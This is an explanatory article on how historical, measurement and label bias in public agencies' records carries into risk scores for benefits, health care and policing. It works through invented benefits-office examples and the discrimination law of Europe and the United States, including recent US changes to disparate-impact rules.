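# Historical bias in risk scores for social benefits, health care and public safety

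## How past records become risk scores

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person, household or place, such as a benefit claim containing an error, a patient needing extensive care, or a defendant offending again after release. Public bodies use risk scores because they don't have enough inspectors, hospital beds or patrol cars to cover every case. Officials once wrote the scoring formulas themselves, and some still do. In machine learning, a program derives the formula from past cases.

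Historical bias is inequality in the world, or in past decisions, that a model learns from records that look accurate. For example, an agency that investigated some neighbourhoods more closely will have more findings from them, and a health system that spent less on some patients will have recorded lower costs for them. A model can learn this bias even if the data has no column for race or income, because other columns are correlated with them.

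### One office, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a city benefits office pays housing support to 40,000 households and has the staff to check 2,000 files a year. Its managers want staff to check the files that contain overpayments.

The risk score starts from the 10,000 files that caseworkers checked over the past five years. Some checks followed a neighbour's tip or a caseworker's hunch, and many came from a campaign in one poor district, so the files are not a random sample. The office knows nothing about the households it never checked. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the people someone earlier chose to check, treat, arrest or release.

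Next the managers choose a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. "Fraud found" depends on how a caseworker judged a claimant's intentions, and "amount recovered" would direct more checks to large families, whose payments are bigger. The managers choose "overpayment found" because it seems the most straightforward. It is still a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, because they care about all overpayments, including those nobody has found. If the office counted every unchecked file as having no overpayment, a district it had checked twice as often would show about twice as many overpayments per household, even if the true rates were equal. Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the real one differs between groups, as it would here.

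The managers then choose the inputs, which are household size, months on benefit, changes in reported income, missed appointments and postcode. They leave out ethnicity and nationality, which are protected characteristics, meaning that discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on them. The rule is formally neutral because it applies to everyone alike and uses no protected characteristic. But in a segregated city, postcode predicts ethnicity fairly well.

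In training, a program searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the label. One common method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds a long series of small yes-or-no flowcharts and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the US food-benefit programme SNAP, trained such a model on records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and used it to predict payment errors in cases from 2024.

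Developers normally hold some files back to test the model. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a lender with 1,000 past cases, who might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for the final test. Because the held-back files carry the same kind of label as the rest, a good result shows that the model predicts what caseworkers recorded, but not that their records were correct.

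Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, writes the remaining steps in notation. X stands for the inputs and Y for the true outcome, which nobody knows when the decision is made. The model f gives a prediction, Ŷ = f(X). A decision rule turns the prediction into an action: D = 1 (check the file) if Ŷ is above a threshold τ, and D = 0 otherwise. In the invented office, the budget allows 2,000 checks for 40,000 households, so τ is the score that marks off the top 5 per cent. The SNAP researchers also rank each state's cases and start from the riskiest, and they warn that even highly ranked cases may contain no errors.

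A caseworker then reviews each flagged file, which is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Council of Europe's *Non-Discrimination and Equality* reports that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. They had no information on why the system had scored an application high, and they tended to fall back on stereotypes about race and ethnicity.

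The caseworker records any findings in a new file, which becomes training data for next year's model. Households that the current model ranked low get no new file. This can start a feedback loop, because the model's predictions affect where officials look and therefore what data the next model is trained on.

### What a flag brings

Benefits agencies score claims and claimants. A high score may lead the agency to check the file, demand documents or stop payment. Agencies also use scores to decide who gets help. Austria's public employment service rated job seekers' prospects, and Baumann reports that its algorithm gave systematically lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. In health care, a patient's score can decide whether they get a place on a care programme or a bed. Police forces score places to decide where to patrol,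 and people to decide whom to put on a watchlist. Courts consult scores when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial.

A risk score can harm people by missing those who need help or by flagging those who have done nothing wrong, depending on whether an agency uses it to allocate help or to decide whom to investigate. Some scores are used for both purposes. A high score for a child may lead to a nursery place or to an investigation of the family, depending on the agency and sometimes on the caseworker.

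Analysts count both kinds of error with a confusion matrix, which compares predictions with the truth. The example below uses 100 households from the invented office and a lower threshold than the real one to keep the numbers readable.

| | Overpayment exists | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, is 20 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, is 12 of 80, or 15 per cent. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, is 12 of 24, or 50 per cent. Both error rates count the same 12 households, so a minister who tells parliament that the system flags only 15 per cent of blameless claimants and a claimants' lawyer who replies that half of all flags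 are wrong can both be right.

The false negative rate is the share of real overpayments that the model misses, 8 of 20 or 40 per cent. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged households that do have an overpayment, 8 of 76 or about 11 per cent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors because the model is right about 80 households in 100, the same number as an office that flags nobody.

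An office that checks only flagged files has data for only the top row of the table. It can calculate its false discovery rate from that row, but it needs to check some unflagged files as well, ideally at random, to calculate its false positive or false negative rate for the whole population or any group within it. Much of the disagreement over real systems arises because the data on unflagged files are missing.

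*Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, ties the choice of error rate to the purpose of the score. It recommends comparing false negative and false omission rates between groups for "assistive" interventions, and false positive and false discovery rates for "punitive" ones. The advice assumes that unneeded help hurts nobody. This is true of a phone call offering advice but not of a hospital bed, because a bed given to the wrong patient is unavailable to another.

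*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America, which the government meant to use to find children who needed support. The model's headline figure was 0.94, on a measure of how well it ranks cases across all possible thresholds. At the threshold that triggered alerts, it detected 73 per cent of the children whom the authorities separated from their families, so roughly one in four of these children had a score that meant "not at risk". A caseworker who relied on the 0.94 would have trusted low scores too much. The auditors also concluded that the system pointed caseworkers to the children who most resembled past caseloads and missed children the state had never noticed.

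A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance in each group. Calibration can conflict with equal error rates, and Baumann stresses that choosing between them is partly a moral decision.

### Historical bias, measurement bias and unrepresentative data

The phrase "the data is biased" can refer to several faults that need different fixes. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a review of what researchers mean by "bias", lists six, three of which concern the records themselves.

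Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" only for cases in which developers measure and sample everything perfectly and the model still does harm because the world it describes is unequal. In the invented office, claimants with steady salaries report the same income every fortnight, while a cleaner whose hours vary has 26 chances a year to report the wrong figure. Even if caseworkers check everybody and record every mistake correctly, people on irregular pay will still have a higher base rate of mistakes, and the model will still direct inspectors to the claimants with the least secure work. In its wider sense, the term also covers past decisions, such as the old campaign in the poor district, whose results look like any other entries in the files.

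Measurement bias arises when a label or input is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. The usual example is racial bias in court risk scores, whose developers use arrests to measure crime. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the link between committing an offence and having an arrest on file is different there. A model trained on arrests therefore reflects patterns of policing as well as offending.

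Data are unrepresentative when they include too few, or none, of the people an agency will use the model on. For example, records that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and thirty-year-old records may not represent Boston now.

The distinction matters because more data corrects only the last of these, representation bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. Her co-worker builds a model to rate job applicants from earlier human ratings and finds that it rates women lower. Adding more women's applications doesn't help, because the human ratings attached to them are biased too. The remedy for measurement bias is a better label or a better way of recording it. For historical bias, Suresh and Guttag suggest deliberately over- or under-sampling so that the training data no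 longer reflect the inequality, which requires someone to decide what the data should look like. Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also suggest that label bias does more damage than underrepresentation, which gets more attention in the research literature than it deserves.

Baumann imagines a model that predicts reoffending from historical data with maximum accuracy. Even that accuracy would not fix several faults that can occur together. Judges may have released far fewer people from some groups, so the data hold little about how those people behave when free. Police may catch reoffenders from some groups less often than those from other groups. And a forecast of reoffending may be a bad moral reason for the decision at hand.

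### Learned models and fixed rules

Governments automated decisions long before they used machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* cites guidance from the Commonwealth Ombudsman in which the traditional case is a system that calculates a rate of payment by formula. Data matching is hardly more complicated. A program compares two databases, such as tax returns and benefit claims, and lists the people whose entries disagree. A learned model differs from both in that its output would change if past investigations had turned out differently.

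By that test, Australia's Robodebt scheme was not a learned model, though it often appears in lists of algorithmic discrimination, including Baumann's. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The welfare department took the tax office's figure for a person's annual employment income and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred under-reporting and asked the person to prove otherwise. It demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

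A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Averaging treats this person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those on benefits, so they seem to owe money that they don't. A Royal Commission found in 2023 that the method did not comply with social security law and often produced inaccurate results. Between 2015 and 2019 the government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money, and in June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 of them, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

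Robodebt's errors came from a false assumption about how people earn, which officials wrote into the rule. They did not learn this assumption from past case files, so cleaner files would not have removed it. Robodebt is therefore not an example of historical bias in a risk score, but it does show that a fixed rule can harm one group more than others, in this case people with uneven earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended remedies that could apply to both fixed rules and risk scores. It said agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and the government should consider a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

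### Kinds of evidence

There are seven kinds of evidence about historical bias, and people often use one kind to answer a question that calls for another. For instance, the SNAP simulation can compare ways of choosing files under fixed assumptions about staff time and corrections, but real caseworkers may be slower or miss more errors than assumed.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
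|---|---|---|
| Theory | If records have a given flaw, what follows for a model trained on them? | Whether an agency's records have that flaw |
| Simulation | How would a system behave over time under stated assumptions? | Whether the assumptions hold in practice |
| Audit of code and data | Which labels and inputs did an agency use, and how do scores differ between groups? | What officials did with the scores |
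| Comparison of scores with outcomes | How often was the score wrong, and for whom? | Whether the recorded outcomes are themselves biased |
| Controlled experiment | Does the output change when only one trait changes? | Whether real cases resemble the test cases |
| Field trial | What changes when officials have the score, compared with officials who do not? | Whether the result would hold in another place or year |
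| Official inquiry or ruling | What did an agency do and know, and was it lawful? | How common the problem is elsewhere |

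## Formal neutrality and material discrimination

The hypothetical benefits office left ethnicity and nationality out of its model. Whether that makes the score fair depends on what equality requires of officials. Under formal equality, they need only apply the same rule to everyone and ignore traits such as race. Supporters of substantive equality also consider how the rule affects people. If it puts a group at a disadvantage that cannot be justified, they call this material discrimination, even if the rule's wording is neutral.

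The US Supreme Court adopted the substantive view for employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the law as forbidding practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

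The justices compared such practices to a fable in which someone offers milk to a stork and a fox, though only one of them can drink it. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, instead interprets the fable as a story of deliberate wrongdoing, because the host knew that one guest would go without. The distinction matters for risk scores because an agency can adopt a biased one without knowing or intending its effects.

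### How the law tests for each kind

In American law, "disparate treatment" means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, while "disparate impact" means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. The European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. Intent is irrelevant to indirect discrimination, so an agency can't defend itself by proving that it meant no harm.

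Neither legal system outlaws every unequal effect. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that has a less unequal effect and that the employer refuses to adopt.

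In Europe the defendant needs an "objective and reasonable" justification. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by reasonably proportionate means. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that this standard is open-ended, so nobody can be sure in advance how a court will apply it. But proportionality also lets a court find that a practice harms a group too much even if no alternative works equally well, a ground on which an American worker who has reached the third step can't win.

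### Rebuilding ethnicity from other columns

Deleting race from the inputs makes a score formally neutral but may achieve little else, as the invented office shows with new figures. Suppose 8,000 of the 40,000 households belong to an ethnic minority. Of these, 70 per cent live in one district, 60 per cent pay low rents and 50 per cent have three generations at one address. Among the other 32,000 households, the shares are 10, 30 and 10 per cent. For simplicity, the three features are independent of one another within each group.

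| Households that match | Minority | Others | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 8,000 | 32,000 | 20% |
| Postcode in the district | 5,600 | 3,200 | 64% |
| Postcode and low rent | 3,360 | 960 | 78% |
| Postcode, low rent and three generations | 1,680 | 96 | 95% |

The three columns together come close to identifying the minority reliably, though none does so alone. The training program uses the combination only if it helps predict the label, regardless of whether it reveals ethnicity. Biased records can make the combination predictive.

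Suppose 10 per cent of households in each group have been overpaid, but caseworkers checked minority files more thoroughly and found nine of every ten overpayments there, compared with five of every ten elsewhere. The records then show overpayments in 9 per cent of minority households and 5 per cent of the rest. A model with an ethnicity column would learn those two rates. Without the column, it would learn a rate of 8.8 per cent for households with all three features and 5.1 per cent for households with none, so nearly the whole gap would remain.

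The office can check 2,000 households. It starts with the 1,776 that have all three features and fills the remaining places from the next-riskiest combination. About 1,870 checks, or 93 per cent, go to a minority that makes up a fifth of claimants. A real model would have more inputs, which would probably weaken the effect. The office applied the same formula to everyone and never used ethnicity. The selected files contain no more overpayments than 2,000 files drawn at random would.

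Deleting the postcode too would help less than one might expect, because low rent and three generations at one address still pick out 3,360 households, 71 per cent of them from the minority. The office may also have a good reason to keep rent, since a wrong rent figure can make a housing payment wrong. An input can be both relevant to the decision and a proxy for ethnicity. An agency that wanted to discriminate could exploit this by choosing the postcode because of who lives there.

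In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them, based on past admission files. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because staff had done so in earlier years. A medical journal concluded that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system.

Deleting data on ethnicity also makes the problem harder to find, because the office cannot then calculate that 93 per cent of its checks go to the minority. Claimants also lack this kind of evidence, which they need to bring a case of indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an algorithm that refuses a bank customer's online loan application. The customer does not see the reason and has no way to learn whether the bank refuses a disproportionate share of women.

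### An accurate model as a legal defence

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) is an influential account of how such models escape the law. It distinguishes five ways in which a model can discriminate without anyone intending it: through the choice of what to predict, the labelling of past examples, the collection of those examples, the choice of inputs, or proxies. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) sets out these five ways.

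The choice of what to predict can disadvantage a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants are poorer on average and live further from the office, traffic jams and late trains will lower their scores, even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

Barocas and Selbst argue that US employment law offers little protection against most discrimination by predictive models. Without intent, a claim of disparate treatment usually fails. A claim of disparate impact does not require intent, but the employer can reply that the model predicts something relevant to the job. Employers will often have this defense because developers build models by searching for whatever predicts best. A model that accurately reproduces existing inequality may therefore be easier to defend than an inaccurate one.

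The argument is persuasive where the label measures what it should. It is weaker where the label is biased, as in the invented office, whose defence would rest on overpayments found by caseworkers who searched some files harder than others. Claimants who could prove this would have a good answer, but a random sample would expose the bias only if caseworkers searched every file in it equally hard. If they searched the sample as unevenly as before, they would again record overpayments in 9 per cent of minority files and 5 per cent of the others. The score would then seem to work, with about 175 recorded overpayments in 2,000 flagged files against 116 in 2,000 random ones.

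### When the groups really differ

Now suppose that the caseworkers missed nothing and the true rates are 9 and 5 per cent, perhaps because more minority households live on irregular pay. The office's records, the model and the list of 2,000 files would be identical to those in the first version, but the score would be accurate.

Defenders of the score have a serious case. The office did not create the difference in pay. The flagged files contain about 175 overpayments, while random checks would find only 116. Making the score less precise would leave more overpayments undiscovered and would not give anyone steadier work.

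Mayson criticises how courts and police use risk scores, but in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) she accepts much of this reasoning. She argues that all prediction uses the past to guess at the future, so in a racially unequal society any method of prediction, whether an algorithm or a judge's intuition, will carry the inequality forward. She therefore expects little from deleting race and its proxies, adjusting scores to equalise them between races, or abandoning algorithms for human judgment. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly points out that an algorithm may look bad beside an ideal world without discrimination and still do better than the people who would otherwise decide.

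Mayson argues that agencies should avoid predicting outcomes that the records measure badly, and should reconsider what they do to people with high scores. A court could respond to a high risk with support instead of detention, where support would work. The invented office could ring high-scoring claimants and help them report their hours correctly. That might prevent a debt, and a household flagged by mistake would only receive a phone call. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, quotes the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, who similarly thinks it may be better to prevent fraud than to pay for an algorithm that detects it.

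This remedy doesn't help when the agency is rationing something scarce, such as hospital beds, and it doesn't correct a biased label. If the 9 and 5 per cent come from uneven searching, friendly phone calls will still go to the wrong households, though they will do less damage than investigations would.

Even when a score is accurate, the way an office uses it can turn a difference between groups into a much larger difference in treatment. In the invented office, the rates of overpayment differ by four percentage points, but the office checks about 23 per cent of minority households and 0.4 per cent of the others. Since nothing else in the example distinguishes households within a group, a household with correct payments is as likely to be checked as any other in its group. The gap in overpayments is a fact about claimants, while the much larger gap in checks arises because the office ranks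 every file and checks only the top 5 per cent.

The office could instead use the score for 1,000 checks and draw the other 1,000 at random. The minority's share would then fall from 93 to about 56 per cent, and the office would find about 145 overpayments instead of 175. A European court could ask whether 30 extra overpayments justify the heavier burden on the minority. An American court that required an equally effective alternative would reject the mixed method because it finds fewer overpayments.

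### Measures that accept the records

Developers often test for bias by comparing error rates between groups. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, object that many such tests treat existing records as correct. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces the recorded labels perfectly will always pass. Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates are both bias preserving. "Bias transforming" measures, such as comparing how often the model selects people from each group, do not assume that the labels are correct.

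The first version of the invented office shows why they worry. A model that predicted every recorded finding correctly would have measured error rates of zero for both groups, so it would pass. But it would flag 9 per cent of minority households and 5 per cent of the others, although overpayments were equally common in both groups.

Wachter and colleagues argue that European discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so an agency that uses a bias-preserving measure in a field with a history of inequality is choosing to keep that inequality and should have to justify the choice. They recommend comparing selection rates between groups, if necessary among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as household size.

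Comparing selection rates exposes gaps that error rates don't show, but equal rates are often the wrong target. If one group is sicker than another, a hospital that offered places to the same share of each group would underserve the sicker one. Comparing only similar people helps if the characteristics used to match them are legitimate reasons for treating people differently. In the invented office, comparing only households with the same postcode, rent and household type would make the gap disappear, because ethnicity entered the score through those features.

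Someone therefore has to decide which differences are relevant, and a formula can't do that. Weerts reached a similar conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor, she found that fairness methods can measure a difference in selection between men and women but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, which population to use for comparison, or how it harms the women affected. She also warned against building equal selection into a model as a constraint, because there are countless ways to satisfy it. For example, the invented office could equalise its checks by inspecting thousands more majority households, without inspecting any fewer minority households.

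Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between calibration and equal error rates seems impossible to resolve only because researchers looking for the right measure restrict their analysis to the moment of decision. He calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. In his substantive alternative, researchers examine why the groups differ and why the decision does so much harm to the people it goes against. Reformers can then address the differences or the harm, with or without an algorithm.

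For the invented office, that could mean collecting wage data directly from employers, so that irregular pay no longer produces mistakes, or recovering overpayments in small instalments. Either reform would help cleaners with changing hours more than fine-tuning the threshold. But wage data may belong to another ministry, and changing the law takes years. Meanwhile, the office still has 2,000 checks to allocate, and Green's approach gives it less guidance on which files to check.

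### Correcting by group

If the office decides that minority households should receive no more than a fifth of the checks and sets a higher threshold for them, two households with the same score may get different treatment because of their ethnicity. In American terms this is disparate treatment, and it gives critics their strongest argument against requiring equal effects.

The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful because the department had no strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have lost such a suit.

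The Office of Legal Counsel bases a constitutional argument on this dilemma. It reasons that nearly every hiring practice affects one group more than another, so employers who are liable for unequal effects will watch their racial totals and adjust their decisions to change them. The government would then be pushing employers into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise. The office applies this argument even to changes that look neutral, if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

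The National Women's Law Center (NWLC) replies that the law targets unjustified practices, and that a statistical gap alone has never been enough to establish liability. An employer can keep a good test. The Supreme Court has not accepted the argument that disparate-impact liability is itself unconstitutional, and it left the question open in *Ricci*. In 2015 it confirmed that people can bring disparate-impact claims over housing, and it required a strong causal link between the policy and the effect, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* recounts.

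Many repairs also treat nobody differently because of ethnicity. The office can tell caseworkers to search every file equally hard, replace a bad label, or select some files at random for checks. The objection is strong against separate thresholds but much weaker against these repairs. An office that introduced random checks solely to reduce the minority's share would still conflict with the Office of Legal Counsel's view of purpose. An office that changed its label because the old one was wrong would have a stronger defense. It would probably need data on ethnicity to discover the error, but it could use those data for measurement without including them in the score.

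### The US retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies in the United States have now largely sided with the critics. The most important change for public bodies concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. This covers many state benefits agencies, hospitals and police forces. The Supreme Court reads the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination. The ban on unequal effects came from regulations that federal departments wrote under the statute. Private citizens have been unable to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, so enforcement depended on the departments.

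On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), and declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and directed the attorney general to start repealing or amending the Title VI regulations. He also ordered reviews of pending cases and existing court settlements that relied on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions.

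The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect and without prior public comment. It deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating, a description that fits risk scores well. The department now reads its regulations as covering only intentional discrimination. In *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, the lawyers Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie (2025) describe the regime that the rule ended as 50 years old.

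The department considered the argument that examining effects can uncover subtle intentional discrimination. It decided that the legal and practical drawbacks outweighed this benefit, and accepted that the change might leave some problems unaddressed. Officials can still use statistics on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, and the department kept its rule that funding recipients should have racial and ethnic data available. An agency like the invented office may therefore still have to hold the figures that show the 93 per cent, but those figures alone would no longer make it liable under the department's rules.

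It is harder to judge how much protection has disappeared in practice. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the old rules since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and it doesn't know how many involved only disparate impact. It made about 21,600 awards over four years. The rules probably deterred some agencies that were never investigated, but case counts can't show how many. Because of *Sandoval*, claimants can't take over the enforcement that the department has given up.

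Other departments followed in 2026. The Commerce Department's rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 16 April, and the Department of Transportation (2026) issued one in June. The Labor Department's rule took effect on 2 July (National Law Review, *Title VI Shift*, 2026), and the Department of Education announced its own change that month. On 23 July, HHS, the federal health department, followed with the change that bears most directly on health scores. HHS will continue to investigate intentional discrimination in the programmes it funds and will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence.

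Change has been slower in housing. In January 2026 the federal housing department, HUD, proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). It later proposed separately to drop the corresponding Title VI rules. Neither proposal can overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the government's long-standing guidelines on Title VII were unconstitutional. The Office would still allow some disparate-impact claims, but it would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks relate to the job. Workers would have to prove that the particular practice caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would narrow it.

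If courts applied the same standard to the invented office, they would probably uphold its score in both versions, because a record of past overpayments is a rational guide to future ones. In the version with uneven searching, claimants could win by proving that random checks work equally well, but to prove this they would need the carefully searched sample, which the office has no duty to collect.

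The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The law firm AGG notes that it does not amend Title VII or displace judicial precedent, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. Benefit claimants who challenge a state agency's score under Title VI cannot bring such claims and must prove intentional discrimination. Some may be able to use state law instead, but the president's order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

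## What models learn from biased records: the mathematics

In the invented benefits office, uneven searching produced recorded overpayment rates of 9 and 5 per cent for two groups with the same true rate. Each of those figures is the product of two numbers. Let p be the share of a group's claims that really contain a fault, and q the chance that a faulty claim enters the records as faulty. If caseworkers never record a fault that isn't there, the recorded rate r is

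r = q × p

A model trained on the records estimates r. If q is the same for every claim, the model understates all risks by the same factor and still ranks claims in the right order. Label bias arises when q differs between groups.

### Two districts with the same fault rate

Suppose a larger agency covers two districts, North and South, and 10 per cent of claims in each are faulty. Caseworkers check 20 per cent of claims in North and 60 per cent in South. They choose claims at random within each district and find every fault in the claims they check. The agency records all unchecked claims as correct, so q is 0.2 in North and 0.6 in South.

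| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Faults found | 200 | 600 |
| Faulty claims filed as correct | 800 | 400 |
| Recorded fault rate | 2% | 6% |

A model that can tell the districts apart will rate a claim from South as three times as risky as one from North. More data of the same kind would make its wrong estimates more precise, not more accurate. The records can also reverse a real difference. If 15 per cent of claims in North were faulty, the recorded rate there would be 3 per cent, still half of South's.

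Testing the model on held-back files doesn't reveal the error. A model that predicts 2 per cent in North and 6 per cent in South will match the recorded rates almost exactly, so it will look well calibrated. A model that correctly gave every claim a 10 per cent risk would seem to overstate the risk fivefold in North and by two-thirds in South. A developer who chose between them on test results would reject the accurate model.

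The recorded rate alone can't determine the true rate. A recorded rate of 2 per cent fits a true rate of 10 per cent with one fault in five detected, or a true rate of 4 per cent with half detected. The agency needs separate information about q, the share of faults detected. Here a log of which claims caseworkers checked would be enough. If it showed that q is 0.2, the true rate would be 2 per cent divided by 0.2, or 10 per cent.

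Police have no record of undetected crimes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures for 2015, when US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without being caught. Chouldechova warns that tests of a score's fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders from some groups more often than others.

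Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest choosing a label for which detection rates differ little between groups. Criminologists have found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe, whereas minorities who commit drug crimes are considerably more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes.

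Errors in a model's inputs are easier to correct than errors in its label. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a black and a white defendant who have sold drugs equally often, though the black defendant has more arrests for it. If the label is accurate, a model that includes race can learn to give drug arrests less weight for black defendants, which a model that excludes race can't do. If the label is biased, adding race doesn't help, because the model has no accurate outcome from which to learn the right weights.

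### Training only on checked claims

Discarding the unchecked claims corrects the bias in the example only because caseworkers chose files at random. They found faults in 200 of 2,000 checked claims in North and 600 of 6,000 in South, or 10 per cent in each. In practice, caseworkers look for files that seem wrong, often relying on signs that nobody enters in the database.

Suppose one claimant in five sends in muddled paperwork. Thirty per cent of the muddled claims are faulty, compared with 5 per cent of the tidy ones, so the overall rate is still 10 per cent in both districts. The database does not record whether paperwork was muddled. In North, caseworkers check only the muddled claims. In South, which they distrust, they also check half of the tidy ones.

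| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True fault rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of claims checked | 20% | 60% |
| Fault rate among checked claims | 30% | 13% |
| Recorded rate if unchecked claims count as correct | 6% | 8% |

A model trained only on checked claims would rate North as more than twice as risky as South. If the agency recorded unchecked claims as correct, the model would rate South as riskier. The caseworkers' prejudice can therefore count against South or in its favour, depending on how the developer treats unchecked claims.

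Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version of this result for police searches. In their model, officers estimate each pedestrian's chance of carrying contraband from recorded traits and unrecorded behaviour. They search white pedestrians if that chance is at least c, the cost of a search, and black pedestrians if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officers' prejudice. As τ rises, officers search more black pedestrians who gave them little cause for suspicion, and a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. A model trained only on searches therefore predicts the same or a lower risk for black pedestrians as prejudice increases, while its predictions for white pedestrians stay the same. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

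They also show that a model inherits the prejudice instead if developers train it to predict whether officers would search someone, or assume that everyone officers did not search was carrying nothing.

Bias reversal does not make the model fair. The theorem compares more prejudiced officers with less prejudiced ones, and it assumes that officers record what they find honestly. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may lead to different results. Still, they show that, contrary to common belief, a model trained on biased decisions need not repeat the bias. To predict the direction of the error, a developer has to know how officials chose their cases and what happened to the cases they left out.

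Courts face the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes a court score is supposed to predict.

### What random checks add

If the agency assumes nothing about the unchecked claims, it can only put wide bounds on each district's fault rate. Caseworkers in North checked 2,000 muddled claims and found 600 faults. The district's fault rate could be as low as 6 per cent, if all 8,000 unchecked claims are correct, or as high as 86 per cent, if all of them are faulty. The same reasoning gives a range of 8 to 48 per cent for South. The ranges overlap, so the agency can't tell from the records which district has the higher fault rate.

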